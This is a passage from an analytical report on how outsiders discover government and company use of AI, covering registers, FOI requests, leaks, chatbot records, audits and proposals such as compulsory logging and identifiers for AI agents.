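A register that officials update once a year will also fall out of date. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later said that it had approved 139. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the others will appear in the next annual inventory. That explanation is plausible, and some approved uses may not have started. Until the next inventory is published, however, people affected by an unlisted tool can't learn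 about it from the register.

Sometimes an organisation does not know that a product it uses contains AI. The FBI told the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) that suppliers may build AI into their products in ways that buyers cannot verify without technical details they do not normally get. Dutch councils seem to have the same problem. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that register entries are incomplete and that bought-in algorithms are a blind spot.

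Chatbots are also difficult to register because a single inventory entry can cover use by thousands of employees. More than three-quarters of the largest American agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to an official quoted by FedScoop. An entry for such a chatbot would not show that an employee had asked it whether to refuse an application.

### Entries that change or disappear

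Readers can learn more by comparing versions of a register than by reading the latest one. DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after a deadline for showing that its high-impact AI met the required safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found several unexplained changes:

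- Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity-checking app for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about the app's safeguards.
- ICE moved its number plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status with looser requirements. It also removed the safeguards section, which had described every item as "in progress".
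- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet in use.
- The Transportation Security Administration deleted the entry for a tool that helps staff to answer customers' questions.

DHS was more honest in parts of the revised inventory. It explained why it had downgraded a visa database, and it described the translation tool's supplier and risks well. But a reader without a copy of the January version would not have known that the tool had been in use for months while the public list suggested otherwise.

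Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. The statements describe an agency's general approach and need not list every system. Many are hard to find or contain little information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Because the requirement concerns AI, an agency could probably comply without mentioning a simple calculation such as Robodebt's income averaging.

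Ben Swift began saving copies of the statements in November 2025, as a minister launched the government's AI plan. A program now visits each agency's page daily and records any change to the wording. By June 2026, the tracker held 112 statements and 436 changes, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* shows that in early 2026 this department, which was responsible for welfare policy under Robodebt, replaced a vague statement with a much longer one. In the new statement, the department named tools such as Microsoft Copilot and said that its use of AI did not include activities that significantly affect individuals. People can now hold the department to that claim, because the tracker would show any later change to it the next day.

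### Estimating what two lists both miss

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many systems are on neither. Suppose, as an invented example, that an official register lists 60 systems, campaigners list 40, and 12 appear on both. The official register has caught 12 of the campaigners' 40, or 30%. If it has caught the same share of all systems, then its 60 entries are 30% of the total, which must be 200. In general,

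*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*,

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists, *m* is the number of systems on both, and *N* is the estimated total. Here *N* = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The lists name 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different systems between them, so an estimated 112 are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

| Systems on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither |
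|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 504 |
| 12 | 200 | 112 |
| 24 | 100 | 24 |

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change a system's chance of being on the other. Real registers rarely meet this condition. If campaigners copy entries from the official register, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. If they focus on systems that officials left out, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

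Even campaigners who never look at the official register tend to find the same systems, because some are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 200 systems, 100 well known and 100 obscure. Each list includes half of the well-known ones and a tenth of the obscure ones, so each has 60 entries. On average, 25 well-known systems and one obscure one will be on both. The formula then gives 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138, which is 62 too few. Classified systems that could never appear on either list would not affect the estimate.

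The British lists show how misleading the result can be. In February 2023, records published under the official standard covered six systems, and the Public Law Project listed 41. If all six were among the 41, the formula would give a total of 41 × 6 / 6 = 41, which would mean the Public Law Project had found every system, but eight months later it had listed 14 more.

Chance and inconsistent names also cause errors. With an overlap of only 12, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 120 to 265 systems, even if the lists are independent. If two of the 12 matches were missed because a department and the campaigners used different names for the same tool, the estimate would rise from 200 to 240. The method is best for showing that a register is probably far from complete. An estimate close to the number of known systems is not good evidence that few remain unknown.

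### Who uses registers

The best argument for registers is that readers do not need to know what they are looking for. People cannot file a freedom of information request for a system they have never heard of, which is Pozen's problem of prerequisite knowledge. But a claimant can look up a department by name in a register and read about whatever systems it has listed.

In the American inventory, the federal health department disclosed that one of its agencies was using AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflicted with the president's orders on diversity. The scholars who lost humanities grants after a similar search had to sue to learn about it. DHS disclosed that ICE had used AI to screen CVs from January 2026. It also disclosed that ICE had scored immigrants from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to abscond. ICE began using this "Hurricane Score" in February 2019 and had stopped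 by July 2026. A lawyer who read the entry would know to ask for a client's Hurricane Score.

Critics reply that officials choose what to put in the entries. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the American inventories at Brookings, told FedScoop that the inventories show what officials "are willing and/or able to reveal". The DHS entry for ELITE, for instance, revealed much less than the leaked material. According to FedScoop, DHS officers had used Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, since May 2025, but DHS did not list it until January 2026, after 404 Media had exposed it.

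Complete inventory entries may still be uninformative. GAO found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026), but the records gave little detail about how well the enforcement tools performed. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, found the lack of transparency troubling even after the government had published more than 3,600 entries.

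The critics are right that a missing entry does not prove that no system is in use, and that an official could cite a register as evidence of openness it does not provide. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called inventories "only as valuable as compliance with them is" in EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). That is a little too severe, since even a partial list gives outsiders the names of systems to cite in a records request, and most of these critics found their examples by reading the inventories.

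Lawyers and campaigners use these registers and inventories. Just Futures Law, an American group of immigration lawyers, and the campaign group Mijente began studying DHS's AI in early 2024 and published a report, "Automating Deportation", that year. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) describes how Just Futures Law later analysed the department's inventory. Journalists have used the same lists to question officials about missing tools and altered labels.

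There is much less evidence that affected people consult registers themselves. The Public Law Project designed its register partly for them, but someone who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to know it exists. In March 2026 the British government analysed whether ATRS records improve public understanding and trust. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions "insights" from this work but doesn't give the results. A link to the relevant record in each decision letter would probably reach more people than the register's website, and would show them which of a department's tools might have been used on their case.

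## How each mechanism fares as AI becomes more capable and widespread

A register can inform people who suspect nothing, but only about the systems that officials list. The other mechanisms also depend on things outsiders do not control, such as a mistake in a letter, a document somebody kept, or an employee willing to talk. As AI improves and spreads, some of these will become rarer and others more common.

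### The mechanisms compared

The delays in this table come from individual cases, so they are examples and not averages.

| Mechanism | Prior clue needed? | Reaches companies? | Cost to outsiders | Delay | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in a decision | No | Yes | Very low | Three weeks to report errors in a US judge's ruling; over three months to learn that AI was involved | Visible errors |
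| Outside tests | Yes | Yes | Moderate to high | About three months from the Instacart test to publication | Testers getting the same treatment as everyone else |
| Public documents and code | Often not | Partly | Low, but higher for taking an app apart | Three weeks for Delta's reply; over a year for the Xinjiang app | Records written for other purposes |
| Notices and access requests | Only who made the decision | Yes, where the law covers them | Low, unless the case goes to court | One month under the GDPR; almost three years for Uber drivers; over five for SCHUFA's score | Records about the person |
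| FOI requests | Yes | Rarely | Low, unless there is an appeal | Almost eight months for the Medicare records; 20 months for a ruling on the tax letters | Records that officials kept and can find |
| Court evidence | Usually | Yes | High | Eleven months for the humanities grants; almost three years without a decision on nH Predict | Kept records and sworn testimony |
| Legislators, auditors and inquiries | Usually | Sometimes | Low for outsiders, high for the state | 17 months for the health insurers; almost seven years for Robodebt | Legal powers and kept records |
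| Journalism and leaks | Not if an insider comes forward | Yes | High for the source | Under three months for the veterans' contracts tool; over ten years for Cigna's PxDx | Insiders |
| Registers | No | Rarely | None | Eight months from first use to listing for Mobile Fortify | Complete and honest entries |

Some of these delays are measured from a request or a lawsuit, and others from the day an organisation started using its system. Most come from successful attempts to discover a system. They can't show how long a typical undisclosed system stays hidden, because nobody can time those still hidden.

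People mostly use tests, FOI requests and lawsuits to get evidence for something they already suspect. These methods will therefore uncover less if people have fewer reasons to become suspicious, even if the relevant laws stay the same.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Older cases suggest that the mechanisms often work together. Redden and colleagues collected 61 cases of governments pausing, cancelling or banning automated systems. Of these, 31 involved systems already in use, nine ended after a trial and three ended during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance.

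Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, and government review or legal challenge played a part in 18, so at least four cases involved both. In many cases, press reports revealed a system that few people had known about.

The study counts cancellations, so its results could differ greatly from a count of discoveries. Canada's Chinook tool is well known but still in use, so it would not qualify. A government can also cancel a system that it had publicly announced. In about half of the 61 cases, the government cancelled the system partly because it doubted that the system worked, and those doubts may have had nothing to do with outsiders.

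The study uses news reports, so it probably exaggerates the role of journalists. Its "legal action" category is also broad, since nine of the 19 such cases in the whole study were city councils voting for a ban.

Above all, the study can't include systems nobody found. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that police may have already tried a product such as Clearview AI's before some of the "pre-emptive" bans on facial recognition. They also finished collecting cases in September 2020, before officials had chatbots.

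### Chatbot use that leaves no contract

Informal AI use makes searches of public documents and registers less effective. It also makes FOI requests harder to word, because there is no product to name. But an official who uses a chatbot may leave a chat history, which can be more revealing than a contract.

In 2025, reporters used Washington state's public records law to get ChatGPT conversations from two cities. Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) quotes media lawyer Steve Zansberg's account of what they found. City workers had used the chatbot for mayoral letters, grant applications, policy documents and replies to residents. Half of the Bellingham mayor's letter asking the state to fund a Native American tribe was copied from ChatGPT. The conversations also led to allegations of bid-rigging.

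The Texas transportation department released its employees' chatbot conversations in the same year, but others have refused. The US housing department rejected a request for prompts used to write policy, citing an exemption for discussion before a decision. DOGE refused a similar request, and Colorado Springs refused a television station's request for the mayor's chats. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether records laws cover conversations with chatbots.

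The exemption makes some sense when an official is trying out policy ideas, but it is harder to defend when the official asks a chatbot whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit. That person could also try an access request under the GDPR, since a prompt containing their letter includes data about them.

An agency might also argue that it does not hold the conversations, because they are stored on the chatbot company's servers. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* suggests that this probably makes no difference in North Carolina, as long as an official made or received the record and has a legal right to retrieve it. Conversations in a personal account on an employee's own phone would be harder to obtain in practice, because the agency may not know the account exists.

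None of this helps if the employee has deleted the chat or the agency doesn't reply. In June 2026, Student Defense (2026), an American legal group, sued the federal Department of Education over five unanswered requests about the department's use of AI in writing regulations and in the ombudsman's office for student aid.

### Better writing and fewer mistakes

Signs of AI in a decision will probably become harder to notice as models write more naturally and invent fewer facts. People who copy from chatbots still leave plenty of traces, and some of the best evidence comes from letters sent to governments. *The impact of AI on UK FOI requests* (foimonkey), by the manager of the request website WhatDoTheyKnow, describes an analysis of more than a million freedom of information requests. The phrase "statutory timeframe" appeared in 0.02% of requests from 2008 to 2023 and in 2.1% in the first half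 of 2025. Some people had left in the chatbot's square brackets marking where to add details.

These traces come from careless copying and the tendencies of particular models, so they may not last. foimonkey has already trained small models to avoid most of them. In the humanities case, a DOGE employee told ChatGPT which phrases to leave out.

Fewer mistakes would also make patterns harder to see. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, and one in 100 of those claimants calls the same law firm. The firm gets ten similar calls and may start to investigate, as lawyers did in Michigan. If better software cuts the wrong refusals to 100, the firm gets one call. That helps 900 people, but the other 100 are less likely to learn that anyone else had the same problem.

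Matched comparisons will probably hold up better than planted text, which newer models are better at ignoring. Comparisons measure outcomes, so if software rejects older applicants more often, counting the rejections will still reveal the difference, however well the letters are written.

### Fewer people who could speak

Automation can remove the people who would have known about a system. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off its fraud detection unit after buying MiDAS, for example. If each of *n* insiders has a chance *q* of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

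1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 1%, an office with 200 insiders has an 87% chance of a leak in a given year, and one with ten insiders has about a 10% chance. These figures are only illustrative because real insiders influence each other, but they show why the size of the group matters.

There is little direct evidence that automation has reduced leaks so far. Insiders exposed the veterans' contracts tool in 2025, and leaked material exposed ELITE in 2026. Engineers at suppliers can also become sources, although they may know how the software works but not what it does to claimants. One insider can now copy a whole system's instructions and results onto a memory card.

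Losing experienced staff also weakens audits, lawsuits and FOI requests, because these depend on someone remembering what a system did and where the records are. The US Small Business Administration found this with its missing AI inventories.

### Models that keep changing

Reporters obtained Rotterdam's fraud model as a single file after the city had stopped using it, so they could test it for as long as they liked. A system that relies on a supplier's online model may change every few months, and the office using it may not notice.

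Frequent software changes are a particular problem for outside tests. Detecting a gap between interview rates of 20% for younger applicants and 15% for older ones takes about 900 applications from each group. Suppose testers spread these over three months, and the employer's software changes each month. If only one of the three versions treats older applicants worse, the average gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to about 1.7. The testers would then need roughly nine times as many applications, because the number required grows with the square of that reduction. They could avoid this by sending all the applications in one week, but the employer might then notice them.

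Documents about AI systems go out of date faster. An FOI request may produce an evaluation of a version that the agency no longer uses, and an annual register can miss several versions. In court, a company may be unable to rerun a disputed decision if its supplier has withdrawn the model. The claimant would then have to rely on whatever the company saved at the time, so version numbers and dated outputs matter more.

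### Decisions spread across several agents

AI agents can carry out a series of steps and exchange information with other organisations' agents. Suppose that Daniel, the claimant in the earlier example, applies to rent a flat. The landlord's agent requests a report on him from a screening company's agent. That agent contacts his bank and his previous landlord, combines their answers and reports that he is a high risk. The landlord's agent then selects another applicant.

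Daniel could send the landlord an access request, but the landlord may know only the screening company's name. If each organisation takes a month to reply and names the next one, he would need three months to reach his previous landlord. The SCHUFA ruling would help if the new landlord relied strongly on the screening company's score, but it would be harder to apply if the decision drew on several answers and none was decisive. An FOI request would not help because these organisations are all private.

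There is still little evidence about such arrangements. Most of the systems that outsiders have exposed belonged to one organisation or to an organisation and its supplier. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the reasons for requiring disclosure apply to agents as well as to older software, because a decision-maker can use secrecy about either to avoid responsibility. The main difficulty may be identifying the decision-maker.

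Agents could make records easier to preserve. When they exchange written messages, the sender and the recipient may each have a copy, so a record can survive even if one organisation deletes its copy.

### AI on both sides of a records request

Outsiders can use AI as well. A chatbot can explain which law applies, suggest which documents to ask for and draft the request in a minute. It can also search thousands of released pages for a product name or a score.

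Such searches can reveal how agencies treat requesters. In *Shadows of Transparency*, Zuijderwijk, Beerepoot and colleagues (2026) used software to study 15,277 Dutch FOI files with about 2.6 million pages. They measured six practices that make records less useful, including heavy redaction and releasing documents in hard-to-search formats. A high score justifies a closer look but does not prove bad intent. They did not measure whether agencies rename things after exposure so that later requests find nothing. That would require comparing the subjects of documents over time, which language models may be well suited to do.

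AI may also help people sue. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who spends most days reading documents from people without lawyers, including some whose cases are too small to interest a lawyer. But a chatbot cannot supply the facts a claimant needs to reach discovery.

#### How much requests have grown

American federal agencies received a record 1.7 million freedom of information requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. AI accounts for an unknown part of this. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) gives researcher David Cuillier's estimate that AI wrote at least part of 29% of the requests the Department of Education received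 in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025. Some of the people who used AI would have sent a request anyway.

Companies that sell information to businesses seeking government contracts send many of the public records requests at state and local level. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year. NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day, which over a year would be more than twice the federal total.

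AI-written requests can also take more work to answer. Requests that foimonkey's detector flagged on WhatDoTheyKnow averaged 249 words, compared with 135 for requests made before ChatGPT. They often covered five years of data, while a person would typically request one to three. The detector wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the older requests, but foimonkey trained it mainly on text from one OpenAI model, so it may miss requests written with other models. foimonkey did not check whether AI-written requests succeed more often.

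American agencies have fewer people to handle FOI requests. At 25 large agencies, the number of full-time FOI staff fell by 16% in a year while backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOI staff, and its simple requests took an average of 171 days. In a survey for the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), one official said their agency had received no requests since February 2025, because it had laid off the team that received them.

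#### New limits on requests

State governments have started to restrict public records requests. Newsroom America reports that California has passed a law declaring that AI systems are not members of the public. Indiana now lets agencies charge people from other states, serve residents first and refuse requests that look like data scraping. These rules respond to a real burden on agencies, but they could also hinder a reporter who asks all 50 states whether they use a particular fraud model.

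British officials have considered lowering the cost limit for freedom of information (FOI) requests, which requires central departments to spend up to 24 hours finding and extracting information, and most other bodies up to 18. The charity mySociety has objected to this idea on its blog. A lower limit would mainly affect complex requests, which journalists and researchers often need. It might also save little, since officials would have to defend more refusals. Most of the recent growth in central government requests came from moving defence records to the National Archives, not from AI.

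mySociety would prefer authorities to publish what they release, so that one person's request can answer another's question. The US health department took a step in this direction in November 2026, when HHS (2026) launched a website with tens of thousands of searchable records. This saves work on popular subjects, but a system that nobody has asked about may still be missing.

#### Software that decides what to black out

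Agencies are also using AI to answer Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Washington Post investigation into tools that automate redactions. Customs and Border Protection was acquiring one from Google, and the interior and justice departments were using products from Microsoft and Veritone.

The health department (HHS) has described its pilot in the most detail. The software finds duplicates, helps decide which records a request covers and proposes redactions, with a reason for each. In one test it processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

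The department reports an error rate below 5% and says staff approve every suggestion. At five seconds per redaction, one person would need more than 200 hours to review all the redactions in that test. The department also says no names or personal addresses were left visible in "the pages manually reviewed", which suggests staff did not check every page. That result shows that the software protects privacy, but it doesn't show whether the software hides information the public should get.

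The lawyer Adam Marshall, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests judging each use of AI in freedom of information (FOI) processing by its risk. Sorting documents and acknowledging requests are low-risk tasks, while wrongly withholding information is more serious. Marshall points out that the Justice Department has not issued the guidance that a federal advisory subcommittee called for in 2024. The government's list of AI uses presumed to be high-impact does not include FOI processing. A requester who receives a blacked-out page may therefore be subject to an automated system without knowing it.

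### Proposals meant to work at scale

Leaks, lawsuits and FOI requests usually expose one system at a time. Other approaches would make organisations produce evidence routinely, before anyone suspects a problem.

#### Compulsory logging

A useful log would record the time of each decision, the model version, the information it received, its output and what the official did next. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and, once the duty applies, organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would often be too short. Thomas Elsbury waited 20 months for a ruling on his request about tax letters, and many people do not learn until much later that they have a reason to ask.

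Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to people's privacy, because the logs may contain medical details, bank records and private letters. An organisation could reduce this risk by restricting access and deleting details that aren't needed for checking a decision.

The duty would fall on organisations that use covered systems and on suppliers that run them. An auditor could catch missing entries by comparing records. If an office issued 10,000 decisions, paid its supplier for 10,000 assessments and logged only 7,000, it would have to explain the difference. This comparison would not catch an employee who used a personal chatbot account, and even network records or questions under oath might miss it if the employee used a private phone.

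#### Notices that software can read

A decision letter could include a code identifying the system, its version and its part in the decision, with a link to the register. Advice charities could then collect thousands of letters and count how often each system appeared in refusals, without relying on odd wording to detect it. Daniel would have known what to request if his letter had included a code for the fraud model.

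Lawmakers could apply this to every organisation that already has to notify people about automated decisions. With a standard format alone, people still could not tell what a missing notice meant, which was the problem with New York City's hiring law. If every letter had to state whether software had influenced the decision, leaving out that statement would be a violation. An insider, an audit or a lawsuit could then expose a false statement. Organisations would still have an incentive to define "influenced" narrowly, and fraud investigators would have a reasonable case for leaving out some details.

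#### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent's identifier would work somewhat like a car's number plate. The agent would send it with each message, and a registry would link it to the organisation responsible. Daniel could use the identifiers to trace his refused rental application from one organisation to the next, provided the landlord had to give them to him.

Developers would have to build in the identifiers, and organisations running agents would have to register them. Banks and websites could enforce the rule by refusing unidentified agents, but they would be less able to catch one that logged in through an ordinary account and behaved like a person. Records offices face the same difficulty, and some now use captchas to screen out automated requests.

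Identifiers could also make it harder for outsiders to test these systems. If a journalist's agent had to announce who was running it, a company could treat it differently from other users, as Uber did to officials with its Greyball tool. A registry could avoid this by hiding the operator's name until a court or regulator asked for it, but a person affected by an agent would then need official help to find out which organisation was running it.

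#### Auditors with direct access

Auditors usually ask an agency which systems it uses, and the agency may not know. With direct access, auditors could search payment records, network traffic and logs themselves, and run test cases on the version of each system in use.

A law granting auditors this access could cover public bodies and require them to write access rights into their suppliers' contracts. Private employers and insurers would need separate legislation, and they would have better grounds to object to routine inspection. An agency could still hide a system by keeping it off the network that auditors inspect, so auditors would also need the power to question staff and a confidential way for insiders to contact them.

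Direct access to a system doesn't require publishing it in full. Cofone and Strandburg propose different levels of disclosure for different audiences, so an auditor could examine a trade secret that a competitor should not see. They also propose demanding more disclosure when error rates look bad. This could scale well, because software can compare millions of outcomes and auditors can then investigate the worst results.

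Auditors cannot tell from logs which decisions were wrong. They would have to reopen old cases, as Michigan did with MiDAS, and use a random sample that included decisions nobody had challenged.
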